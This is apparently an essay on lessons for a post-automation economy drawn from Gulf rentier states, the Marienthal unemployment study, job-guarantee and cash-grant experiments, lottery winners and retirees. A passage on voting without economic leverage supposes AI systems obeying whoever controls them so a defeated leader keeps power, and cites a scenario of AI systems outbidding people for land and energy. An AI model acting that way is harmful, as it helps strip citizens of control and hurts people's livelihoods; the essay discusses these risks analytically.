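Alaska pays its residents a small dividend and leaves them to earn the rest of their income, while Kuwait gives most of its working citizens a government job. The *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), a regular review by the International Monetary Fund, reports that about 80% of employed Kuwaitis work for the state. These state employees earn 40% to 60% more than they would in comparable private jobs and work shorter hours.

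Kuwait is a rentier state, which means it is funded by income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens' work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the concept in 1970. Carnegie also calculated that oil supplied 93% of Kuwait's government revenue in 2007/8. Based on IMF estimates for 2025, the share is still about 91%, including returns on investments the state bought with oil money.

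Kuwait's public payroll costs more than 31% of GDP. In principle, the country could pay for it without selling any oil. Its investment fund is worth about 640% of GDP, so the 5% return that the IMF assumes in its projections would bring in 32% of GDP a year. But the IMF warns that the payroll could reach 45% of GDP by 2050 if hiring continues at its current pace.

Foreigners do most of the other work, in Kuwait and in its neighbours. The figures for Kuwait below come from the Global Payroll Association's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026), and those for Qatar from GLMM's *Qatar*, a table published by a research programme on Gulf migration:

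| | Kuwait, June 2026 | Qatar, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens with jobs | 496,000 | 127,000 |
| Share of them working for the state | 80% | 82% |
| Foreign workers | 2.8 million | 2.1 million |
| Foreigners' share of private-sector jobs | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| Foreign domestic workers | 883,000 | 169,000 |

Qatar's 82% includes jobs in state-owned companies. Only 8% of working Qataris have jobs in private firms. Chan and colleagues note that in 2001, more than 60% of the national workforce already had public jobs in most Gulf countries, and 90% did in the United Arab Emirates.

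Migrants in the Gulf states do much of the work that machines would do in an automated economy. Foreign customers pay for the oil, and the state passes part of the money to its citizens as salaries.

### Life on the public payroll

Public-sector employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Chan and colleagues attribute this to secure jobs, better pay and lighter workloads. The finding covers Arab countries in general, not just the Gulf, and compares only people with jobs. A Kuwaiti clerk with little to do still has a title, colleagues and somewhere to go in the morning, so we can't infer from the clerk's satisfaction how people would feel if they got the salary without the job.

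State jobs are attractive enough that many young people wait for one. Chan and colleagues, drawing on research in Saudi Arabia, describe much of the region's youth unemployment as a choice to wait. In Kuwait, 21,667 citizens registered as job seekers in 2025, and about two-thirds of them wanted a government post, according to The Times Kuwait's *Shift in workforce trends as more Kuwaitis turn to private sector employment*.

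Waiting for a state job can make financial sense. Suppose a private job pays 100 a year and a state job pays 150. Over thirty years, the private job pays 3,000 in total, and so does a state job that starts after ten years of waiting. Ignoring interest and pay rises, someone whose parents can support them could therefore wait almost ten years and still earn more.

How people feel during the wait is harder to establish. Pinto and Graham (2021) found that men of prime working age who were outside the labour force were unhappiest, most stressed and angriest in the United States, and much more content, in relative terms, in the Middle East and North Africa. Pinto and Graham think this is because informal and unstable work has long been common there, so being without a job carries less stigma. That explanation fits the region's poorer countries better than Kuwait or Qatar, where most citizens who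 work have secure jobs.

Surveys also provide little information about boredom or status. Kuwaiti men, for example, often spend their evenings at a *diwaniya*, a regular gathering in a home's reception room. The gatherings give them company, but life satisfaction scores don't show whether they also bring respect to a man who has no job or a job with little to do. Finding out would require observing how people spend their days over a long period.

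The evidence on women is even thinner, although they hold most of Kuwait's state jobs. GLMM's *Kuwait* counts 225,000 Kuwaiti women and 152,000 Kuwaiti men in government employment in early 2025. Together with GLMM's private-sector figures, this means that 87% of employed Kuwaiti women and 80% of employed Kuwaiti men worked for the state. In the Emirates, by contrast, women held 70% of citizens' private-sector jobs in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *UAE*.

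These figures leave out people with no job at all. Only 54% of Qataris take part in the labour force, according to *Ministry of Labour unveils national strategy for effective workforce 2024-2030*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office. The rest may include students, retired people and parents at home. Data on their wellbeing would be the most relevant to a future without jobs, especially if researchers could separate those who chose to stay at home from those who didn't.

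### After the oil price fell

Gulf rulers traditionally collected little tax from their citizens and sold them cheap fuel, power and water. Scholars saw this as a bargain in which citizens got benefits and rulers did not have to answer to taxpayers. The theory implied that rulers would find it hard to withdraw the benefits.

After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments in the region cut subsidies and raised taxes without giving citizens more say in return. In a paper described in Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019), the energy researcher Jim Krane argues that these changes contradict the theory. Chan and colleagues, citing other work by Krane, report that when the public objected to subsidy cuts, the authorities often responded with more repression and tighter limits on civic life.

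Kuwait moved more slowly. Its energy subsidies still cost 7% of GDP in 2024, the highest share in the Gulf, and the IMF is still urging it to introduce a value-added tax. The number of Kuwaitis in government jobs rose by 43% between late 2014 and early 2025, according to GLMM. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could obstruct cuts, which may be one reason for the slow pace. The Carnegie Endowment remarked in 2008 that Kuwaiti politics did not fit the theory that more oil money brings more autocracy. But the emir dissolved the parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. The government now plans new taxes and civil service reform, and is considering how to reduce energy subsidies.

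The Emirates pushed citizens towards private employers. The number of Emiratis in private-sector jobs rose from 37,500 in 2021 to about 170,000 in December 2025, according to Ghaith (2026) in *UAE labour market sees record growth in five years*. It had passed 190,000 by mid-2026, according to Ata in *More than 190,000 Emiratis now employed by UAE private sector*.

This doesn't mean that firms needed more Emirati workers. According to the UAE government's *Emiratis employment in private sector*, companies that miss their hiring quota have paid a monthly charge for each missing citizen since 2023. The charge started at 6,000 dirhams (about $1,630) and rises by 1,000 dirhams a year until 2026. At 9,000 dirhams, a firm would save money by paying a citizen 8,000 to do nothing. Some of these jobs probably involve useful work, but we can't tell how many from the total. A government could use similar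 quotas to keep people employed alongside AI, at companies' expense.

### Why a state might neglect people it does not need

Some writers on AI take the Gulf and other rentier states as a warning. They argue that modern states serve their people because they need them. Industrial countries needed skilled workers, so they built schools and hospitals. They needed taxes, so they wanted people to prosper. They also had reason to listen to people, because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI could do all of this work, including the soldiers', governments would lose these reasons to spend money on people or listen to them.

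The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* develops the comparison with oil. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people either bring in money or can affect who stays in power. Its title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need human officials and soldiers, and oil eventually runs out.

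The argument also casts doubt on the hope that people will keep paying for human service. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that even if parents always prefer human teachers, schools still need funding. A government that no longer needs educated workers would have less reason to provide it.

There is some evidence that resource money weakens democracy. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. The increase exceeded the sample's overall trend and was greater among larger producers. Even if the same relationship held for AI revenue, that revenue might never decline, and governments would then not face the pressure that pushed these countries towards democracy.

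Yet the Gulf monarchies all built generous welfare systems for their citizens, as Oxford University Press' *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East and North Africa* (2020) notes. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

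Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers shared the oil money when they feared a revolt and otherwise kept it. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts this but doubts that the threat of revolt would help people much after automation. Rulers could return to repression once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might remove the danger altogether.

The treatment of migrants also complicates the argument. The Qatari economy depends on foreigners for nearly all its workers, yet citizens, whose work it needs far less, get the secure jobs and the pensions. So economic usefulness does not guarantee good treatment. Employers can replace one migrant with another from abroad, so each has little bargaining power. Citizens have family ties to officials, a recognised claim on the state and the ability to cause political trouble at home. People without useful work might keep those advantages in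 their own country, but people who depend on another country's AI companies would be foreigners to that country's government and would not have them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. They think the second influence is easy to overlook because we have never seen it disappear. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

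This can happen without anyone seizing power. A company that replaces its staff with AI makes more money and spends some of it on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking part of the economy, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

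Gulf citizens resemble the milder outcome, since they are well off but have little say in government. The comparison may be too reassuring, though, because Gulf rulers have always needed human workers, officials and soldiers, even if many of the workers came from abroad.

### Norway

Norway also found oil but remained a democracy. Its public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, which treats Norway as proof that good government can break the resource curse. It also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

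Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, cautions against copying Norway. When oil was discovered, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a press that watched the government. One reader of the series objected that Norway and Congo, the series' example of failure, differ in too many other ways to show that institutions made the difference. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but Masi and Ricciuti's result is based on more than two countries.

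Norway is weaker evidence of what happens when a state stops needing its people. Oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with roughly 91% in Kuwait. Most of the rest has to come from an economy in which Norwegians work, so the government still has good reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a windfall while they work and pay taxes, but not that they would keep control once they stopped.

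The timing is encouraging for countries that are already democracies, because they would have their institutions in place before the money arrived, as Norway did. Most of the world's people do not live in such countries. Norway's oil fields also couldn't be moved abroad to avoid tax, while AI companies could build their next data centre in another country.

### Voting without economic leverage

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for companies run by AI. To the objection that such companies would gradually disempower people, it answers that the remedy is political, because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls hopes of this kind "simply delusional". It argues that democracies already fail to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates, so they will not restrain the owners of AI either.

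The dismissal goes too far, given how much social spending in rich countries has grown over the past century. Pensioners have no economic leverage, since employers no longer need them and they can't strike, but governments that depend on their votes rarely cut their pensions. However, today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to collect their own one day. Owners of AI would have no such reason to support everybody else.

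Election results also depend on people to enforce them. A president who refused to leave office today would need thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and enough of them might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a president who lost an election might be able to stay in power. Laws that kept people in command of the army and the courts could preserve some of this protection, even if machines could do the work better. Technical safeguards that made AI systems refuse illegal orders could also help, provided the government couldn't disable those safeguards.

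Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for a different reason. He says it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies' growing influence over politics and culture would make this difficult. But Jedlička is right that people could still do it.

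He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can bring down even a sound one by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect to lose their leverage could likewise use it early, by striking or voting for rights and ownership that would be hard to take away later. Gulf citizens had little chance to do this, because the oil money arrived before most of them could vote.

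## Marienthal: a village that lost its factory

The textile workers of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, were used to exerting economic pressure, unlike most Gulf citizens. They struck for higher pay in 1890, until the army stopped them, and joined a national textile strike in 1925. They had a union, a lending library and a clubhouse they had built in their spare time. The mill closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. After that, the people of Marienthal mostly lost interest in politics. The University of Graz's *The Marienthal Factory & Workers' Settlement* notes that socialists at the time, by contrast, tended to think of an unemployed person as a revolutionary.

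In their 1933 book *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel called the village a "weary community". According to Freund, the Social Democrat Otto Bauer had suggested that their research centre study unemployment. The historian Clavey (2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked the book's place in Austrian Marxist debates. The researchers would presumably have preferred to find a village ready to fight, which makes their account of its passivity more believable.

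When researchers began work in Marienthal in December 1931, 367 of the 478 families had nobody in a job. Incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. Unemployment relief lasted 20 to 30 weeks, and the smaller emergency payment that replaced it also ran out. The rules kept villagers from filling their free time with small paid jobs, because anyone who earned money on the side could lose their relief. One man lost his for playing the mouth organ for money.

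### Free time in the village

Lotte Danziger, a young psychologist, lived in Marienthal for about six weeks, and her colleagues kept visiting until mid-May. The team decided that nobody should be there just to watch, so they handed out clothes, held a free medical clinic and taught a dressmaking course, taking notes as they went. They kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, and collected figures from the library and the clubs.

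Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently taken over another village's books. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, although unemployed readers paid only 4 groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost 10 groschen but lost only 27% of its subscribers, so price alone does not explain which paper people dropped.

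The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members between 1927 and 1931, and a nationalist athletic club lost half, although both charged unemployed members almost nothing. Clubs that saved people money did better. The cycling club, which helped members insure their bicycles, stayed the same size, and a cremation society grew by 19%.

Unemployment may not explain all of this decline, because some comparisons start before the mill closed and some active villagers had moved away. Some activity also recovered after the first shock. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager complained of having to force people to perform.

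Towards the end of the study, someone noticed that the men walked more slowly than the women. The researchers hid behind a window with a watch and timed people on the main street:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Walked at about 3 miles an hour | 7 of 33 | 10 of 17 |
| Walked at about 2 miles an hour | 18 of 33 | 4 of 17 |
| Stopped at least twice on the way | 46 of 68 | 5 of 32 |
| Did not stop at all | 6 of 68 | 12 of 32 |

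Nobody had timed the men while the mill was open, so these figures alone can't show that they had slowed down. But most of the men no longer wore a watch, and their accounts of their days are also consistent with a slower pace. One 33-year-old described the end of his morning by writing that "in the meantime midday comes around". Others listed a five-minute errand as an hour's activity. Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning doing nothing in particular and 31 did only small chores.

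Most women spent the morning on housework. Jahoda and colleagues describe them as unpaid rather than unemployed, because they still had meals to cook and children to dress at fixed times. Their days were easier than when they had done the same housework after a shift at the mill. Yet nearly all wanted to go back, and many said money was not the only reason. A woman of 29 said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

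The researchers also sorted families by how they were coping. They studied 100 families closely and used what they knew of the rest to estimate shares for the whole village. The incomes are in schillings a month, adjusted for family size:

| Attitude | Typical signs | Share of families | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Tidy home, plans, still looking for work | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned | Tidy home, few wants, no plans | 70% | 30 |
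| In despair | Tidy home, no hope | 2% | 25 |
| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, no effort | 5% | 19 |

A difference of about five schillings a month determined whether a family could buy sugar or have the children's shoes mended. Jahoda and colleagues thought that families would slip from one group to the next as their relief ran out and their clothes wore out. That is plausible, but they observed each family for only a few months. In some families, the man may have started drinking or stopped looking for work first, and made the family poor as a result.

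### Jahoda's five benefits and Fryer's objection

Half a century later, Jahoda listed five latent benefits that a job provides besides pay: time structure, social contact, collective purpose (working towards goals shared with others), status and regular activity.

Each has a counterpart in the village. The men lost their time structure when they no longer had to be anywhere at a particular hour. The women kept theirs but missed the company at the mill. The empty meetings and unread newspapers suggest a loss of collective purpose. The men also lost status. Other people had known a man by his trade, and now 52% of the men gave their occupation as "unemployed". Even with the whole day free, the men did very little. Nobody looked after the village park, and weeds covered the paths.

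Jahoda thought losing these benefits was the main cause of unemployed people's distress. The psychologist David Fryer disagreed. As Chan and colleagues summarise his argument, lack of money causes most of the harm because it leaves people unable to plan or control what happens to them.

Much of the evidence from Marienthal fits Fryer's view equally well. The families that coped worst were the poorest. Planning was hard when nobody knew whether the next payment would come, and one man sent 130 job applications in his first year without a reply. Money worries may also explain the drop in reading, which seems to count against Fryer because the library was free. One woman who now read less said she had other problems to think about, and those may well have been rent and shoes. Everyone had lost both their work and most of their income, so we can't tell from Marienthal which loss mattered more.

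Creed and Macintyre tested both theories by surveying unemployed people in Australia. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing. Lack of status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but lack of social contact and regular activity did not. So both theories were partly right. But the survey covered a single point in time, and someone who is already depressed may feel poorer or see less purpose in the day.

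### What happens after a job loss

Plant closures provide better evidence on cause and effect because a firm that closes dismisses everyone, while a firm that dismisses only a few people may choose those who are already ill or struggling. A Danish study of closures found that workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. If 20 in every 10,000 of these workers would normally have died in a year, a 79% increase would bring the number to about 36. Deaths from suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness all rose.

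Denmark has a generous welfare state, so a safety net does not prevent all the harm, but money still matters. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but not the Europeans. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk. These results support Fryer, although Americans and Europeans also differ in how they think about work.

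Some studies find that unemployment leaves people less happy even after they get another job, especially if they were unemployed when young. An American study with newer methods cast doubt on this, but a German study using the same methods found effects that lasted at least five years.

According to research cited by Chan and colleagues, unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but may feel about as good during an average day. This is because many people don't enjoy working, and unemployed people have more time for things they like better.

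Suppose someone with a job rates eight hours of work at 4 out of 10 and eight hours of leisure at 7, for a daily average of 5.5. An unemployed person who enjoyed leisure just as much would have sixteen hours of it and an average of 7. If an unemployed person's average is instead 5.5, they must enjoy leisure less than the employed person does.

This may explain how Marienthal could seem both cheerful and hopeless. One December evening, the men at the workers' club entertained each other with hunting stories, including one about turning a tiger inside out. An observer who saw only that evening might have thought they were doing well. Similarly, mood scores could be good in an automated economy with excellent entertainment even if many people felt their lives were going nowhere.

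### Do unemployed people see less of each other?

Jahoda's claim about social contact has held up less well. In surveys across Europe, unemployed people don't necessarily see friends and family less, and in some cases they are more likely to be among the most sociable. They take less part in clubs and in outings that cost money, but Chan and colleagues report that this seems to result largely from poverty. Unemployed people also spend much of their time with others who have no job, possibly to avoid being looked down on.

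The evidence from Marienthal partly supports this. Men stood talking on street corners for hours, and about 80 people a day came to the workers' club. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that personal relationships survived better than people's ties to work and institutions. Couples quarrelled more, and neighbours sent the authorities 21 unfounded accusations of illegal earning in 1930–31, compared with 3 in the previous two years, but people also fed each other's children.

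The decline of the clubs is harder to explain by poverty, because they had cut their fees to almost nothing. Many people probably still had others to meet but no longer had a reason to meet them. The women at home had also lost the company of their coworkers, which a survey that counts only friends and relatives would miss.

### Paying people to work or just paying them

A better test of Jahoda's and Fryer's theories would give some people a job and others the same amount of money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. They randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks:

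| Group | Weekly pay | Task | Gain in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 taka ($0.60) | A five-minute survey | – |
| Cash | 450 taka ($5.30) | The same survey | 0.06 |
| Work | About 450 taka | The survey and about three days' work | 0.21 |

The job was somewhat like the Marienthal study. Four times a day, workers walked around their block and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers the results would help charities plan their services.

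The last column combines measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control over one's life and stability. The gain from work was too large to be put down to chance, unlike the gain from cash. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. By comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

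Some workers might have exaggerated their happiness to please an employer who was also asking the questions. But the workers as a group also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to fake. After eight weeks, about two-thirds were willing to work another week without pay. Of those, more than three-quarters would have kept working even if offered 200 taka to do something easy instead.

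This is strong evidence that work can help people in ways that money does not. Hussam and colleagues estimate that the cash at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week, so the amount was not trivial. The job also lasted only two months and still helped, which weakens the objection Fryer could make that two months of payments can't give a refugee control over the future.

The experiment gives less support to Jahoda's list. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the job's social side or its purpose for the community explained the gains, and workers otherwise spent their days much as the cash group did. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. Life satisfaction rose significantly in both groups, so money improved how people judged their lives, though it did little for the other measures.

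The job was also unusually pleasant. It was part-time and low-stress, and nobody could lose it for poor work. A warehouse job under constant surveillance might help people much less, or even harm them. Few others in the camps had work, so the job may also have given these people a status it would not give if everyone had one.

### A guaranteed job in the same place

Ninety years after the original study, the Austrian employment service tried giving jobs to the unemployed people of Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, any resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months could have a job there. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) measures the effects of the programme, which Kasy and Lehner helped design.

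Participants trained for about two months. Some then got jobs with ordinary employers, usually with a wage subsidy. Most joined an organisation created for the programme, where they renovated furniture, looked after gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The organisation adjusted hours and tasks to people's health and family duties. Nobody had to accept a job, but everyone who received an offer after the training took it.

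Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs with similar backgrounds and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the second group had begun training but did not yet have jobs. About 43 people answered. This table uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher is better:

| | Score of those still waiting | Gain for those who started early | Chance of so large a gain with no real effect |
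|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 44.2 | 19.9 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 61.5 | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Activity | 55.5 | 11.1 | 5.7% |
| Social interaction | 56.9 | 8.5 | 12.3% |
| Collective purpose | 55.3 | 6.3 | 15.7% |
| Time structure | 67.0 | 5.0 | 17.3% |

Overall wellbeing rose by about 15 points, but symptoms of depression and anxiety did not clearly improve. The sample was so small that the gains in the last three rows could be real or due to chance. The results also understate the effect of having a job, because not everyone in the first group was working yet. If the programme helped only by getting people into jobs, the effect of having one would be about twice as large as the measured effect.

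Unlike the refugee experiment, this one does not separate the effects of work from those of money. The first group's income averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the second. The largest gain was lower financial strain, as Fryer would expect, but money alone may not explain why people also felt more recognised.

A further comparison with long-term unemployed people in similar towns found comparable effects, which largely persisted a year later. It also found that people still waiting for their jobs already felt better, higher in status and more included than unemployed people elsewhere. The training may have helped, but so may knowing that they had a job coming, since Fryer stressed the importance of being able to plan.

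The programme cut long-term unemployment to less than 1% of the working-age population, with no sign that it took jobs from other residents. It temporarily raised the employment service's spending by 28%, and participants' extra income fully matched the added spending.

Most of these jobs existed because a public body decided to create them, yet they made people feel more recognised. That is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to create work after automation. But the gardens and the museum needed human workers in 2020. Neither experiment tested whether people would feel as valued if they knew a machine could do the same work better and their employer employed them out of kindness.

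### When everyone is out of work

The shame of unemployment depends partly on other people. In a review of 29 studies, unemployment did more damage to wellbeing in countries with a stronger belief that adults ought to work. In Germany, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner or the other adults at home were also out of work. It also hurt less when more people of the same sex in the region were unemployed, even though high unemployment makes a new job harder to find.

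Jahoda and colleagues suspected something similar. They saw none of the extreme distress that others had reported among German vagrants, and thought that people might despair at higher incomes than in Marienthal if some of their neighbours still had jobs. But they had no partly unemployed village to compare with. Marienthal also had some contact with working people. In essays for the local school, some children from nearby villages wrote that they were glad their parents still had jobs.

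Some harms of unemployment can be worse when many people are out of work. The Danish study found that losing a job increased deaths more where local unemployment was high. Perhaps those workers felt less ashamed but took longer to find another job. People who still have work can also become less happy as unemployment rises around them, possibly because they worry about their own jobs or feel unable to leave a bad one.

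If AI replaces some occupations years before others, the first people to lose their jobs will be worse off than those who lose theirs later, because most of the people they know will still be working. The fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in occupations exposed to AI may be an early example. The psychological effects of unemployment may last especially long for people that age.

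Full cognitive automation with capable robots would put nearly everyone out of work, and the stigma of unemployment might then fade. Marienthal suggests that this would not be enough to prevent resignation, since most families there were resigned even though almost everyone was unemployed. Hardly anyone still expected the mill to reopen, but poverty and the risk of losing their relief if they earned anything made it hard to build a different life. People with a secure income would not face those two problems.

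## Lottery winners, cash recipients and retirees

Marienthal's families had plenty of free time but almost no money. Lottery winners, people on regular cash grants and retirees with pensions can stop or cut back paid work without financial ruin. Many of them also chose how much to work, which hardly anyone in Marienthal could do.

### Lottery winners who kept their jobs

In surveys of American and Swedish lottery winners, between 85% and 89% kept working, according to Chan and colleagues. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish survey to $7.2 million in one American survey, in 2026 dollars.

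That American survey is small. For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao wrote to winners in Ohio and Iowa, and only 16% replied. Of the 117 they analysed, 100 were still working, most of them full-time for the same employer. Some had little choice, because the prizes started at $23,000. Those who kept working had won an average of $2.59 million in 1999 dollars, compared with $3.63 million for the whole group, so the 17 who quit must have won nearly $10 million on average.

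Lottery winners are much more likely to quit work after a large prize than a small one. Arvey and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Roy Kaplan in which nearly 80% of people who won $1 million quit their jobs, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000. A million dollars bought much more then than it does now. In a later Kaplan survey, only about a quarter of the million-dollar winners stopped working.

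Lottery winners often used the money to work somewhat less. Furaker and Hedenus (2009) found in *Gambling Windfall Decisions* that about 24% of Swedish winners had taken unpaid full-time leave, often for just a few weeks, and 16% had shortened their hours. Fewer than 12% had quit, and 62% had done none of these things.

Surveys like these depend on who replies. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, avoided this problem by using official records on about 200,000 Swedish players. It compared only people with the same chance of winning, such as those who held the same number of tickets in the same draw, so luck alone decided who won more. Over nine in ten had won less than $1,400, but nearly 1,500 prizes were worth at least a million kronor (about $140,000), which was almost six years of the median Swede's after-tax income.

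A prize of that size lowered the winner's annual earnings by 5.5%, the working week by 1.3 hours and the chance of having a job by 2 percentage points. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation, and they earned less from self-employment. Few seem to have used the money to start the business or career they had always wanted.

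American winners may cut back on work more than Swedish winners. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Over the rest of their lives, Swedish winners gave up earnings worth 17% of the prize if they won at age 20 and 4% if they won at 60. The Swedish figures count only the winner's own pay after tax, so the real gap between the countries is smaller than it looks. An older survey of Massachusetts winners, cited by Cesarini and colleagues, put the American figure at only 11%.

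Chan and colleagues write that the high share of winners who stay in work "underscores the non-financial value of work". Most winners are weaker evidence for this than that suggests, because they keep the prize whether they work or not. For example, a clerk on $50,000 a year who wins $400,000 and invests it at 4% would have $66,000 a year by staying in work and $16,000 by leaving, so someone who cared only about money would stay too. Multimillionaire winners are better evidence. One of them, a 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million, told Arvey and colleagues that it would not affect his or her work habits.

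Winners also live among people who work, so those who quit will find most of their friends busy during the workday. That would not happen if everyone stopped working at once, but then people who got bored could not go back to a job, as 6% of the winners in Ohio and Iowa did after a few months.

For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winning a large prize made people more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Satisfaction with their finances seems to explain much of the gain. Most winners kept their jobs, so this is evidence about people with both money and work.

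### A thousand dollars a month

A regular payment is closer to what governments might offer after automation. Starting in late 2020, the nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. It chose them at random from 3,000 participants and paid the other 2,000 people $50 a month.

Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the payments reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by 2 percentage points and their working week by about 1.3 hours. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, a difference of roughly 13 cents for every extra dollar they received. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not get better jobs, and there was no clear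 increase in education except perhaps among the youngest.

In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller and colleagues found that cash recipients felt less stressed and had less trouble affording food at first, but these gains were short-lived. By the second year, their mental health was no better than the comparison group's.

The reason is unclear. Recipients may have got used to the money, or started worrying about when it would stop. The first year also fell in the pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually valuable. Lottery winners keep their money for good, and their satisfaction lasted, but the two studies measured different things. Among the lottery winners too, money improved how people judged their lives more than it improved their mental health, and the Rohingya refugees who received cash without work showed the same pattern.

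Recipients still needed to earn money on top of the $12,000 a year, so the trial can't show what people would do if they were given enough to live on. Neither can the research on Alaska's much smaller dividend.

### Retirees

Retirees are the largest group of people without jobs, and in rich countries most of them do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, even though their health and income have usually declined.

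The psychologist Mo Wang followed people into retirement. About 70% felt much the same afterward. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often because they had left a stressful or unhappy situation. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low, but the samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so they may have missed some who fared badly.

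They may also hide differences between people who chose to retire and people who did not. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced out, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for a relative. These retirees report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even when researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. Many of them may belong to Wang's group with a dip and a recovery, since the shares are similar, but nobody has shown this.

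Rohwedder and Willis, whom Chan and colleagues cite, found that early retirement causes a significant drop in mental ability, which satisfaction surveys don't measure. They compared countries with different pension rules, because comparing retirees with workers would not have shown whether retirement harmed people's memory or people with failing memories retired. Pension rules apply to people whatever the state of their memory, so they help to separate the two explanations. Later studies found the same effect within the United States and Britain. The drop is larger for men.

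On average, people also lose a little of their sense of purpose when they retire. But retirement often increases it for people in physically demanding jobs with little freedom. A warehouse worker and a surgeon could therefore react very differently if AI and robots took over both their jobs.

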